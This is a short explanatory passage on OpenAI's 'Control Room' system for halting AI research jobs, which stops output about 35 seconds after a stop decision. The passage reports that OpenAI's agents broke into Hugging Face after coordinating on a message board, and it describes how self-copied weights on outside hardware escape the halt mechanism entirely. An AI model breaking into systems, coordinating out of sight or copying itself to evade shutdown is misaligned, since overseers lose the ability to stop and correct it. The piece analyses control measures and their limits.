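In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it, and also stops model output if the system itself fails. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring system or a person marks a job for termination, and the servers check the job's permission and refuse the next time it requests model output. The delay occurs because the servers store recent permissions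 for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

The instances could do very little work in 35 seconds. At 47 tokens per second, 7,000 instances would write about 11.5 million tokens, or between 1.4 and 14 days of work for one person. They could still do damage if they needed only one more command to delete something. The longer delay comes before the decision, while people find out what is happening. In July, OpenAI's agents had been using their main message board for about three days when they broke into Hugging Face.

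A halt is more disruptive when more of the workforce is suspect. If only one diverted job is misbehaving, the developer can stop it and lose almost nothing. If the aim behind the misbehavior is in the weights, every other copy has it too, and the developer would have to withdraw the model from all its customers to be safe. Managers might hesitate to do that on the evidence of a few odd transcripts, even if they could shut the model down in seconds.

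Copies on outside hardware run without permission from OpenAI's servers, so Control Room has no effect on them. Defenders would have to track them down site by site, and a single surviving set of weights would be enough to start more copies on new servers.
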